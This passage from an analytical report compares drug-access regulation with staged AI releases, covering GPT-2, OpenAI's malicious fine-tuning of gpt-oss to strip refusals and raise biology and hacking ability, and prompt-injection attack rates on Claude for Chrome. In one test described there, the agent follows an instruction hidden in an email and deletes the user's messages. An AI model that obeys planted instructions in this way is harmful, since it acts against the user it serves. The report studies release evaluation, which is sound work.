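Critics have long complained that Schedule I is circular, because a drug needs evidence of medical use to leave it and the restrictions make that evidence hard to gather. The appeals court accepted a version of this complaint in 1991, but the five-part test that followed still requires clinical trials, and critics still make the same complaint.

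Schedule I allows approved research, and Epidiolex went through three randomised trials while in it, so the schedule does not literally block the research a drug needs to leave it. But it does make that research more expensive. A company with a purified compound and the prospect of selling an approved medicine may be willing to pay the extra cost, while few investors have the same reason to fund trials of a plant that anyone can grow. Circularity also doesn't fully explain why marijuana stayed in Schedule I. One of the DEA's objections in 2016 was that the plant's chemistry varies, which more trials would not have changed.

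Still, the government has come close to conceding the point. Announcing the April order, Blanche said that it "allows for research on the safety and efficacy of this substance". Under the five-part test, proof of safety and efficacy was supposed to come before the move, but Blanche was relaxing the restriction partly to get that proof.

The order may lead to less research than he hoped because, according to the Congressional Research Service, special registration rules for marijuana research still apply whatever the drug's schedule. A smaller change that lets scientists obtain marijuana from state-licensed suppliers without federal liability may be more useful. Scientists previously had to rely on DEA-registered sources, and they can now study the products that patients actually use.

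The two-part test avoids the circle in a different way, by counting medical experience outside clinical trials. For marijuana, that experience existed only because states had licensed medical use that federal law prohibited, and because Congress had stopped prosecutors from interfering. The evidence for removing the restriction was therefore available because the restriction had partly failed. A criterion that depends on this is awkward, because supporters of a drug would have a reason to get it into wide use first and ask for permission afterwards, while a drug whose restriction held would never build up the record it needed. A regulator who wants practical experience to count has to provide a lawful, supervised way to acquire it.

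### Did a new test produce the new answer?

The test for medical use changed between the 2016 refusal to reschedule marijuana and the 2023 recommendation to do so, though the drug's pharmacology did not. According to The Drug Report, the FDA official who oversaw the marijuana review acknowledged at the hearing that the agency had used the two-part test instead of the five-part one. Opponents of rescheduling conclude that the government looked for a standard that marijuana could meet.

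The Justice Department's 2024 opinion contains the best answer to this. If the DEA had been reading "accepted" too narrowly, some of its results were wrong, and a correct reading was bound to change them. State programmes had also continued to add patients and practitioners, but none of that experience could count under the five-part test, however much of it there was. FDA officials told the auditors, more mildly, that the two-part test was "an additional framework" and that approval of a new drug remains the most straightforward way to establish a medical use.

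The DEA's lawyer gave a less satisfying reply at the hearing, arguing that opponents could not use the proceeding to challenge the standard HHS had adopted, according to Law360's *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's Standard*. Even if such a challenge belongs elsewhere, that does not show that the standard is good.

Kreit expects rescheduling to have consequences well beyond marijuana and thinks it could transform the Act itself. Mikos thinks the DEA is mistaken, whichever of the two tests it uses, to let a lack of medical use override all the other evidence. If he is right, officials could have moved marijuana without loosening the definition of medical use, by arguing directly from evidence that it is less prone to abuse than the other drugs in Schedule I.

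The government had a sound legal reason to change the test but changed it at a bad time. HHS introduced the two-part test while reviewing marijuana, the first drug that would pass it. Opponents would have had a much weaker case if the department had published the test and invited comments before starting that review. Anyone who rewrites a release criterion while a particular AI release depends on it will likewise be suspected of changing it to get the result they want.

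### Does the enforcement agency hold too much of the decision?

The DEA can reject a petition, and it decides who may take part in a hearing. The judge works within the DEA, and the agency's head normally makes the final decision. Yet the agency's main job is to enforce the restrictions under review. It has good reason to be slow, because it will be blamed if it loosens restrictions on a drug that turns out to be dangerous, while patients who go without a useful medicine are hard to count.

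On paper, the Act guards against this by assigning the scientific questions to HHS. On one reading, it leaves the DEA authority over only the three factors about abuse. The 84 matching decisions suggest that the DEA seldom holds out against HHS, and when it resisted on marijuana, the Justice Department's lawyers overruled it. Giving HHS the whole decision would not obviously make it faster either, since the three-year wait on xylazine was at the FDA, which is part of HHS.

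In the marijuana case, the DEA's caution mattered less than its superiors' wishes. One president asked for the review, another ordered the Justice Department to hurry, and the DEA, which had refused to reschedule marijuana in 2016, was calling witnesses in favor of rescheduling in 2026. Moving the decision to a health agency would not remove this pressure, because the president can also fire the health secretary. The administrative law judge is somewhat more insulated from it, but can only recommend an outcome to the DEA, which makes the decision.

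## What other ways are there to write access rules for drugs?

Officials applying the Controlled Substances Act have only a few schedules to choose from, however good their evidence. Pozen and Lawrence (2026) argue in *Science* that the schedules often force a choice between prohibitions that predictably backfire and a hands-off approach that leaves users open to exploitation by companies. Researchers and regulators have tried other kinds of rule. Some researchers add up a drug's harms into one score, the FDA sets conditions on the use of some risky medicines, and Australia lets individually authorised psychiatrists prescribe two otherwise banned drugs.

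### Adding up the harms

The British government dismissed David Nutt as a drugs adviser in 2009 over his views on how harmful different drugs are. Nutt, King and Phillips (2010), in *MCDA Comparison of Drug and Alcohol Harms in the UK*, scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine cover harm to the user, such as death from an overdose, dependence and lost relationships. The other seven cover harm to others, including crime, economic cost and family breakdown.

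The method, multi-criteria decision analysis, has two stages. A panel of experts first takes each criterion separately. It gives 100 to the worst drug on that criterion and places the others in proportion, so a drug at 50 does half as much of that kind of harm and a drug at 0 does none. But the worst drug for litter and toxic waste may do far less damage than the worst drug for overdoses. In the second stage, the panel therefore judges how much the swing from 0 to 100 on one criterion matters compared with the same swing on another. These judgments become weights, which the panel scales so that they sum to 1. A drug's total harm is then

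H = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₆s₁₆

where each s is the drug's score on a criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. In an American version with 18 criteria, Broman (2026) and a panel of 17 experts gave death from a single use a weight of 0.081. Fentanyl scored 100 on that criterion, which added 8.1 points to its total. Prescription opioids scored 50, which added about 4.

In the British study, alcohol came first with 72 points, ahead of heroin (55) and crack cocaine (54). Panels in the European Union, Australia, New Zealand and Canada also put alcohol first. The American panel put fentanyl first with 90 points, alcohol fifth with 73, and magic mushrooms last with 3, although magic mushrooms are in Schedule I.

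Broman's team also compared its scores with the US schedules, counting Schedule I as 5 points, Schedule V as 1 and unscheduled drugs as 0. The correlation was −0.26, so the panel rated the more tightly controlled drugs as, if anything, slightly less harmful. A drug's schedule is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does. This is not quite a fair test of the law, though, because even a mild drug can be in Schedule I if it has no accepted medical use.

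The American scores correlate strongly with those of four earlier panels (between 0.72 and 0.89). Broman's team takes this as a sign that the American scores are valid, but the panels were not independent. Phillips, who co-wrote the British study, ran both the American and the Canadian meetings. According to *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT*, one senior author took part in all five of the earlier ranking studies it identified, which probably made their results more alike.

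### What a single score leaves out

Someone has to choose the weights. In *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011) point out that Nutt's panel weighted overdose deaths 80% as heavily as deaths that drugs cause in other ways, such as through disease or accidents. That is a value judgment that death counts can't confirm, and the public may not share the experts' values. Broman's team concedes that "data cannot provide weights" and suggests asking the public, politicians, police and drug users for their own weights.

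The choice matters less if changing the weights leaves the ranking the same, and the top of the ranking mostly stays the same. The American panel would have had to raise the weight on overdose deaths from 8.1% to 15% before the order of its four worst drugs changed. Fentanyl stayed first even with that weight at zero. Lower down, small disagreements can change the order. *Drug harms in Canada* (Crépault, Russell and colleagues, 2026) reports that some panel members thought the estimate of how many people use methamphetamine was too low, and a higher estimate would have moved methamphetamine above cocaine.

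Another problem with adding up the scores is that a weighted sum misses how harms can make each other worse. Caulkins and colleagues observe that a substance that caused only dependence would be like water, while a deadly substance that nobody wants is like arsenic. Neither is much of a social problem, but a substance that is both addictive and deadly is. A total can also hide who suffers. The Canadian panel scored the harm expected when an "average" person uses each drug, and multiplied it across the whole population. Solvents scored low because few Canadians inhale them, though they do a great deal of damage in some communities.

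The 2010 study had a related flaw. It scored harm to users per person but harm to others mostly for society as a whole, then combined the two with weights of 0.46 and 0.54. Tobacco scored 37 for harm to users and 17 for harm to others, so its total was 0.46 × 37 + 0.54 × 17, or about 26. GHB, a sedative some people take at parties, got 19. Tobacco's total was only about a third higher, but Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and only 50,000 GHB users, so the difference in harm was surely larger. Crépault and colleagues, who included Nutt and Phillips, corrected this by accounting for the number of users on every criterion. Tobacco then came second in Canada with 45 points, behind alcohol with 79.

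The most serious objection for anyone deciding on access is that these studies measure harm under existing law. Alcohol does so much damage partly because it is legal and cheap, and methamphetamine pollutes partly because criminals make it in crude laboratories. A regulator needs to know how much changing the rules would change the harm, which a ranking under today's rules can't show. In a newspaper interview that the psychedelics group MAPS reposted, Nutt replied that there were too many unknowns to take each drug's legal status into account. He said that relative harms "could change a lot" if the law changed, but later said the ranking probably would not change enormously. These answers conflict, and the first seems more plausible.

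Nutt's general defence is that his rankings are "good enough to be useful", according to Medical Xpress' *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011). He argues that every legal classification already reduces a drug's harms to one point on a scale, so it may as well be based on evidence. Caulkins and colleagues would rather give officials a table with a column for each kind of harm and at least two rows for each drug, one for present law and one for the proposed change. This is a better tool for a release decision, though somebody still has to predict the harms under the proposed change.

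One advantage of scoring over the American eight factors is that a critic can see each weight and recalculate the result with a different one. But a score doesn't determine what access a drug should have. On the 2010 scores, any cut-off between 27 and 54 would ban crack and permit powder cocaine, even though people can easily make crack from it. The scores also leave out benefits, which a regulator has to weigh when deciding whether to let patients have a drug.

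### Access with conditions: clozapine

The FDA considers a medicine's benefits when deciding whether to approve it. If a warning on the label isn't enough to ensure that the benefits outweigh the risks, it can require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). A REMS may require prescribers to complete training, patients to join a registry, or pharmacies to check a test result before dispensing the drug. Manufacturers must periodically assess how well the programme works, and the FDA can then revise or end it.

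Clozapine is an antipsychotic for people with severe schizophrenia whose symptoms persist on other medicines. It can cause severe neutropenia, a sometimes fatal shortage of infection-fighting white blood cells. According to Farchione (2024), in *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products*, the FDA has restricted the drug's distribution since approving it in 1989, and all its manufacturers had shared one REMS since 2015. Prescribers, pharmacies and patients had to enrol, and patients could keep getting the drug only if their prescribers reported the results of regular blood tests.

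The programme ran badly. A revised version started on 15 November 2021, and four days later the FDA announced that it would not enforce parts of the programme, according to a timeline from the manufacturers' group (CPMG, 2024). Citeline's *Is A Clozapine REMS Still Needed?* reports that operational and technical problems had kept the programme from ever being fully implemented or enforced.

In its re-evaluation, the FDA asked whether the risk of severe neutropenia had changed since 1989, whether health professionals now knew more about it, and to what extent they tested their patients' blood. It reviewed published research and reports of side effects, and worked on new studies with a Boston hospital, the Department of Veterans Affairs and its own monitoring network. Together, these studies covered 20 years of data (FDA, 2025).

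The FDA found that the risk was highest in the first months of treatment and never fell to zero, and that frequent blood tests were still necessary. But by then more prescribers understood the risk, and medical training and guidelines covered it. In November 2024 the agency asked two advisory committees, sitting jointly, whether the programme's reporting and training rules were still necessary for safe use. They voted 14 to 1 that each was unnecessary, as Healio (2024) reported.

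Patients and caregivers told the same meeting that the programme sometimes kept people from getting clozapine. This is a serious harm when other drugs have failed these patients, because an interrupted prescription can leave them without an effective treatment. It is less clear how many patients were affected. The FDA's briefing paper used the manufacturers' reports to estimate how many patients a year might have had treatment withheld or delayed, but the agency later corrected that passage (FDA, 2024).

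From 24 February 2025, the FDA no longer expected anyone to take part in the clozapine programme, and it formally removed the programme on 13 June, according to its *Information on Clozapine* (2025). Pharmacists no longer need to see patients' blood test results, but doctors should still test on the schedule in the prescribing information, and the label still carries the FDA's most prominent type of warning.

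Clozapine therefore became easier to get, though it was no safer. The FDA had asked whether the restriction was still needed to make people take a precaution, which is much easier to answer than whether the drug had stopped being dangerous. In its announcement, the agency said that doctors know more about testing, but it gave no figure for how many of them do it, although this was one of the three questions. That weakens the evidence, because doctors who know about a precaution may still not take it, particularly once nobody checks.

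The one dissenter on the committees, the psychiatrist Walter Dunn, preferred to keep a testing requirement for the first 18 weeks, when the risk is greatest. This would have removed most of the burden on long-term patients and kept the check when it was most likely to save a life. But new patients would still have faced the paperwork that was keeping some people off the drug. Another panelist, the epidemiologist Sascha Dublin, wanted to support monitoring without "a punitive and technocratic approach", according to PsychiatryOnline.

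### Access through authorised professionals: Australia

Australia relaxed control of two drugs with much less evidence behind them than clozapine, which was an approved medicine with decades of use. On 3 February 2023 its medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), decided to let authorised psychiatrists prescribe MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder and psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, for depression that other treatments have not relieved. The change took effect on 1 July.

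Both drugs had been in Schedule 9 of the country's Poisons Standard, whose drugs can be used only for research. They moved to Schedule 8, for controlled medicines, but only for those two conditions, and remain in Schedule 9 for any other illness. Each drug is therefore in two schedules at once, as marijuana now is in the United States.

Australian law gives the decision-maker a list of factors to consider. TGA's *Notice of final decisions to amend (or not amend)* (2023) sets them out:

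- the risks and benefits of using the substance
- what people use it for, and how much
- its toxicity
- its dosage, formulation, labelling, packaging and presentation
- its potential for abuse
- anything else necessary to protect public health

The official who decided also considered a national policy framework that includes therapeutic value, and acknowledged that the therapeutic value of both drugs was "not established at this time". That would ordinarily have kept them in Schedule I in the United States. In Australia it was one consideration among several, and the official concluded that with enough controls the benefits would outweigh the risks.

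Mind Medicine Australia, a charity that promotes these treatments, had applied for the change in March 2022. The TGA had refused similar proposals in December 2021, and the official provisionally refused the new ones in October 2022. Less than four months later, the TGA approved the change. In between, a trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* had found that a single 25 mg dose of psilocybin reduced depression over three weeks significantly more than a 1 mg dose. Nutt had also given the regulator a presentation. He declared in the 2026 Canadian study that he is an unpaid ambassador for Mind Medicine Australia.

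The public had also sent in more than 3,400 submissions on each drug. Most were brief and personal and did not address the lack of established therapeutic value, but the official treated their number as a reasonable indicator of how serious the problem was. Numbers like these show that many people want new treatments, but not that the treatments work, and an organised campaign can produce that many submissions.

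The published reasons rely mainly on the controls. A psychiatrist must get approval from a research ethics committee and then from the TGA, and must justify a treatment plan to both. Authorised prescribers must regularly report how many patients they have treated and any harmful effects. Possessing either drug without a valid prescription or other authority is illegal.

The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Psychiatrists had urged caution, partly because there were no established protocols for the treatment. The official agreed that there were none, but made each psychiatrist responsible for devising one and persuading the two reviewers that it was sound. The notice lists advice from the TGA's scheduling committee among the materials considered but doesn't include the committee's recommendation, so readers can't tell whether the official followed it.

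An article in Medical Xpress (2023) criticised these controls, saying that nobody had defined adequate training in psychedelic treatment and that psychiatrists did not have to work under anyone experienced in it. It also predicted that treatment would be expensive, because a typical course involves about 40 hours of therapy and a dosing day lasts around eight hours. If that is right, the rule has widened access mainly for people who can pay. An expert quoted by Scimex (2023) compared the Australian scheme with the one in Switzerland, where doctors have applied for permits for individual patients since 2014 without needing an ethics committee. The Swiss authorities issued 101 permits in the first half of 2022.

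Australia's approach answers the complaint that Schedule I blocks the evidence needed to move a drug out of it. Australian psychiatrists can lawfully gain experience with psilocybin and must report the results, and the TGA has said it will consider new trial evidence in any future application to change the scheduling. But prescribers' reports have no comparison group and come from people who chose to offer the treatment, so they are more useful for detecting harm than for proving benefit.

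### Widening access and tightening it again

| Approach | Before access widens | How control can tighten again |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted scoring | Experts score each harm and agree on weights; officials must still choose a cut-off | A panel can score the drug again, but only officials can act on the new score |
| REMS, as applied to clozapine | The FDA must conclude that the label alone keeps the benefits above the risks | The FDA can strengthen the label or require a new programme |
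| Australian authorised prescribing | The TGA must judge that controls reduce the risks enough; each psychiatrist then needs two approvals | A psychiatrist without a current authorisation cannot prescribe; the TGA can also change the schedule |

A regulator can only tighten control in time if it learns that something has gone wrong. Australia made reporting a condition of access, so evidence about harm should grow as more patients get the drugs. By contrast, when the FDA ended its clozapine programme, it also ended compulsory reporting of blood tests, and it now asks patients and doctors to report side effects voluntarily. If doctors gradually stop testing, the agency may find out from infections that testing could have prevented.

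## What evidence did AI developers use when they released in stages?

Like Australia's drug regulator, developers who release an AI system in stages hope to learn from each stage before deciding on the next. What they learn matters only if some possible result would have stopped the release. There is enough public information to check whether this was true for OpenAI's text generator GPT-2, its open-weight model gpt-oss and Anthropic's browser agent.

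### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

GPT-2 continued any passage of text that a user gave it, often coherently for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model on 14 February and explained that the company would hold back the full version. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and spam. The company first released a version with 124 million parameters, or weights, then one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

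The February announcement set no condition for releasing the rest. OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy again in six months and said it was not sure the decision was right. It adopted staged release as a plan only in May, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). In its May update, OpenAI listed what it had weighed, including how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others might publish a similar model, signs of misuse, and demand to use the model for good purposes. These are factors, like the eight in US drug law, and nobody outside the company could have predicted from them when the next version would appear.

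By August, OpenAI had come closer to setting a condition for release. It planned to release the full model within a few months, but wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this. Release had become the default, though OpenAI did not define how serious the findings or misuse would have to be to prevent it.

### What the partners found

Four research institutions studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before the public could download them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's final report on the release, includes their work and the terms of the partnerships. Each partner had to report on its research every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

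Even with that limit, a partner might worry about losing access after an unflattering result. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later suggested a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, partly to remove this worry.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers would believe the model's fake news. In their last survey, the three larger versions each generated 300 stories from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about a seized North Korean ship. For each version, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a scale from 1 to 10, the 355-million version averaged 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, and OpenAI wrote that the small increase made it "more inclined" to release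 the full model.

This is weaker support than it looks. Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more respondents. Nineteen readers also gave the full model top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the next-largest version. A propagandist can generate many stories and use only the best, so the best ones matter more than the average. OpenAI also compared the full model with a version it had published three months earlier. The full model scored 0.19 points higher than that version, but 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter version. If a developer compares each model only with its previous release, a series of small increases can add up to a large one that no single comparison shows.

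Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied extremist use of GPT-2 by fine-tuning it (training it further) on texts from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. Each fine-tuned model quickly learned its ideology's vocabulary and wrote mostly consistent propaganda. GROVER, an existing detector, missed most of the machine-written text but almost never flagged human writing as machine-written. The researchers found this somewhat reassuring, because if such a detector flags even one or two percent of a network's posts, investigators have reason to suspect that a machine is writing them.

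OpenAI's own detector identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy. In August, OpenAI had written that a detector would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy in real use. To see why, suppose 1 in 100 posts on a website is machine-written and the detector is wrong equally often about machine-written and human-written posts. Out of 10,000 posts, a detector with 95% accuracy would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so more than four in five flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, about nine in ten flagged posts would be machine-written.

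The detection threshold was the closest thing to a release criterion in the process, although nobody had made detection a condition of release. The detector fell well short of that threshold. OpenAI released the model in November even though it acknowledged that 95% was too low for a detector to work alone.

### The search for misuse, and the copies

OpenAI also watched websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, mostly soon after the first press coverage, but they seemed to understand little about the technology. It found no working code for misuse. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that skilled groups, such as those working for states, don't plan in public, and that several governments had already experimented with GPT-2. The search therefore provided good evidence only about amateurs, not about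 the people most able to run a disinformation campaign.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. MIT Technology Review reported on their model at the end of August, more than two months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2.

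OpenAI's November post listed five findings. Four were problems: people found the text convincing, extremists could fine-tune the model, detection was hard, and researchers had no agreed way to study the model's biases. The fifth was that OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a later submission to the US government, OpenAI said this was why it had felt confident enough to release the weights. The November post also gives another motive, which by then seems to have mattered almost as much as the risk. OpenAI wanted to give other developers a complete example of a staged release, so it kept to its original plan even though others had released larger language models since August.

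### Did the delay achieve anything?

People disagreed about this at the time. EFF, a digital rights group, thought the "release strategy" could have been much better whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model, and objected to hints of danger without evidence. MIT Technology Review collected other views in August. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the delay was not very useful because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a useful precedent. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research group to which OpenAI belonged, called it a useful experiment because it had made researchers debate how to publish risky work.

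Vanya Cohen, who had helped build the Brown copy, argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models were the best tools for recognising text from models like themselves. OpenAI's detection research is evidence against part of this argument. Its best detector used RoBERTa, a language model that does not generate text, and it worked better than a detector of the same size built from GPT-2. Defenders mainly needed samples of the full model's writing, and OpenAI had published a large set of these in May while still withholding the weights.

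Cohen was right that the delay did little to stop copying, but it gave researchers time for studies that would otherwise have come after release. It is impossible to tell whether the delay prevented any harm, because the search found no misuse of the versions people already had.

### gpt-oss: testing what an attacker could make

After GPT-2, OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until 2025 (Fortune, 2025). It offered GPT-2's much stronger successor, GPT-3, through an API instead. In July 2025, chief executive Sam Altman postponed the release of gpt-oss, the company's new open-weight model, about a week before its planned launch and gave no new date. The company wanted to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Altman said that once weights are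 out, "they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025).

Once a developer releases a model's weights, other people can train the model to stop refusing, and the developer can't step in. The developer therefore has to test versions modified in this way, because results for the model as released show little about the harm it could do. In one test of long questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and gave it further training in biology, it scored above the company's estimate for human experts.

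Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this approach malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain a model of this quality but not build one from scratch. They then retrained the larger of the two gpt-oss models as such an attacker might. They first rewarded it for answering dangerous requests, until it refused almost none. Next, they made one version as capable as they could in biology, using web browsing and expert material, and another in hacking, using practice puzzles from security competitions. OpenAI did not release either version.

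The tests were meant to answer two questions, which OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out:

1. **Could attackers fine-tune the model to a "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity?** OpenAI had already defined this level in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere.
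2. **Would the release significantly advance what open models can do in biology?** The model card gives no figure for how big an advance would count as significant.

The retrained version of gpt-oss did well on written questions about biology but fell short of experts at finding mistakes in lab procedures. It scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below the High level, on all but one internal biology test. In cybersecurity, retraining hardly helped. The model came close to o3 on the hardest competition puzzles but could not complete any of five simulated attacks on a network, even with hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field.

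The answer to the second question changed during testing. At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found that the retrained gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model. Then two more Chinese models came out, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added them to the comparison and found that on most tests at least one open model came close to gpt-oss. It launched gpt-oss on 5 August, less than four weeks after the postponement.

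Marginal risk is worth measuring, but this case shows that it is an awkward condition for release, because a developer can meet it by waiting for a rival to publish something similar. Wallace and colleagues also recognised that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases, so they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI did so here, and its first question is the better model for a release criterion because a competitor's launch can't change the answer.

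### How much should the gpt-oss result reassure anyone?

The comparison with other open models was probably biased against gpt-oss, because OpenAI retrained only its own model and so probably underestimated what an attacker could get from the others. The worst-case estimate is less certain. Wallace and colleagues had fairly small training datasets and gave the model simple tools, and they acknowledge that a better set-up might have improved its performance. The study also used only the methods available in one summer, whereas people can keep the weights indefinitely and retrain them with later methods.

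Outside experts reviewed the method, whereas GPT-2's partners had studied the model but not OpenAI's grounds for releasing it. OpenAI received 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had called highly urgent. For example, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting that used procedures the model could not have found online. It rejected a proposal to drop an older test that covered real laboratory work imperfectly, because it thought the test still provided information that the others did not.

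METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wrote 17 of the recommendations. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a suggestion was in scope only if the company could carry it out within 14 business days. A deadline is understandable, but it meant that reviewers could not ask for a three-month study, even if they thought the decision depended on it. That seems wrong for a release that nobody can undo, where the launch date should depend on the evidence.

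### Filtered training data and Kimi K3

A developer can also try to make an open-weight model less capable of harm by leaving dangerous material out of its training data, but OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is a reason for caution. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biological material in the model's training data, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

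Filtering a model's training data may work and still have a small effect compared with the model's general improvement. Suppose a developer removes material about cyberattacks and the new model scores 80% on a hacking test instead of 90%, while the previous model scored 30%. The filter lowered the score by 10 points, but people defending a network still face a model that scores 50 points higher than the last one.

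Such a score would also apply only to the model as the developer had trained it. Anyone with the weights could retrain it on the kind of material the developer left out. A score for a version retrained for hacking, like the one OpenAI produced for gpt-oss, would be better evidence for a decision about open weights.

Open-weight models can already help with hacking. British and American government evaluators jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for the previous best open-weight model and 28.5 for the leading American models. According to TechInformed, the agencies concluded that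 someone who already had a foothold in a small, poorly defended business network could direct Kimi K3 to attack that network autonomously.

Kimi K3 would have had trouble passing OpenAI's second question if it were applied to hacking, because it got clearly further than the best open model before it. It looks much less alarming when compared with the leading American models. A developer that wants to release can pick the milder comparison unless its criterion names one in advance.

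### Claude for Chrome: "much closer to zero"

Claude for Chrome is an agent, an AI system that takes actions for its user. It works inside a web browser, where it can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms with the user's own logins. This exposes it to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email for the agent to follow. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude read an email claiming that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and it deleted the user's emails without asking.

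Anthropic opened the agent to 1,000 subscribers of its Max plan in August 2025. Before going further, it wanted to look for more kinds of attack and get the success rates "much closer to zero", according to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. This is a clearer condition than any OpenAI had set for GPT-2, since it names the thing to measure and the direction in which it must move. But it contains no number. Anthropic then widened access twice:

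| Stage | Who could use it | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 123 attacks in 29 scenarios | 23.6% without safeguards, 11.2% with them |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | An automated attacker with 100 attempts in each setting | 1.4% with Claude Opus 4.5 and improved safeguards |
| 2026 | Everyone on a paid plan | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 0% with Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, 0.3% with Fable 5, all with safeguards |

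Willison (2025) called the first of these rates, 11.2%, "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such an agent without complete protection. The figure came from a mode in which Claude acts without asking. By default, Claude asked permission before risky steps, so most pilot users had more protection than the test included. Even so, a one-in-nine attack success rate is alarming for software that can open a person's email, and a small trial with volunteers was about as much access as that result could justify.

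By November, attacks succeeded much less often, mostly because of better safeguards and partly because of a better model. On the new test, attacks on the older Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 10.7% of the time with the old safeguards and 2.0% with the improved ones. Anthropic said these improvements had informed its decision to widen access, but warned that even a 1% rate is a meaningful risk. It later reported a rate below 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8 on its internal tests.

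Before the last stage, the newest models had a 0% failure rate on Anthropic's original test, even without the extra safeguards, so the company retired it and commissioned harder attacks. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 failed the new test 16.7% of the time. Anthropic had given essentially the same set-up to all Max subscribers based on a 1.4% failure rate in earlier testing. The tests count attacks somewhat differently, but most of the gap must come from better attackers.

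A numerical threshold alone would therefore not have made Anthropic's condition much stronger. Had the company promised to wait for a rate below 2%, it would have passed in November on one test and failed badly on the other. A threshold for attacks also has to specify who is attacking, how many attempts they get, and when the test must be replaced. To Anthropic's credit, it moved to the harder test before the widest release, even though it could have advertised a perfect score on the old one.

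The attack success rate also doesn't account for how many people are exposed. Suppose every user encounters one hidden instruction. At 11.2%, the 1,000 pilot users would suffer 112 successful attacks. At 1.4%, 8,000 users would suffer the same number. In the final stage, Anthropic also let Claude act without approval for each step, relying on a classifier to check its actions instead. Each expansion needed a lower rate than the one before to keep total harm from rising.

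Anthropic had given real-world feedback as a main reason for the pilot. In later posts, it said that monitoring real use had supplied new attacks for training, but it did not report how many attacks users encountered, so outsiders can judge the release only from laboratory results. This lack of data matters less than it would for a model with open weights, because Anthropic can still strengthen a classifier or switch the agent off if the tests prove to have been too easy.

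### Conditions, evidence and outcomes

| Release | Condition stated in advance | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | None in February; from August, release unless partners' findings or misuse changed the plan | Credibility surveys, extremist fine-tuning, detection at about 95%, a search of public forums | Full weights released after nine months, with detection still well below the 99.9% OpenAI thought necessary in practice |
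| gpt-oss (2025) | The High level in OpenAI's existing framework; no figure for a "significant" advance over other open models | Deliberate retraining for harm, comparison with open and closed models, outside review of the method | Weights released less than four weeks after the postponement |
| Claude for Chrome (2025–2026) | Attack success "much closer to zero", with no figure | Success rates of 11.2%, then 1.4%, then 0% to 0.3%, each on a different test | Access widened from 1,000 users to all Max subscribers, then to every paid plan |

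## How did Claude Mythos go from withheld to released in 2026?

Claude Mythos Preview was skilled at breaking into software, so it could endanger people who didn't use it, whereas a hijacked browser agent mostly endangers its user. Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would withhold the model. Nine weeks later, it released a model of similar strength to the public with new safeguards. The US government restricted the new model three days after its release.

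### Why Anthropic held the model back

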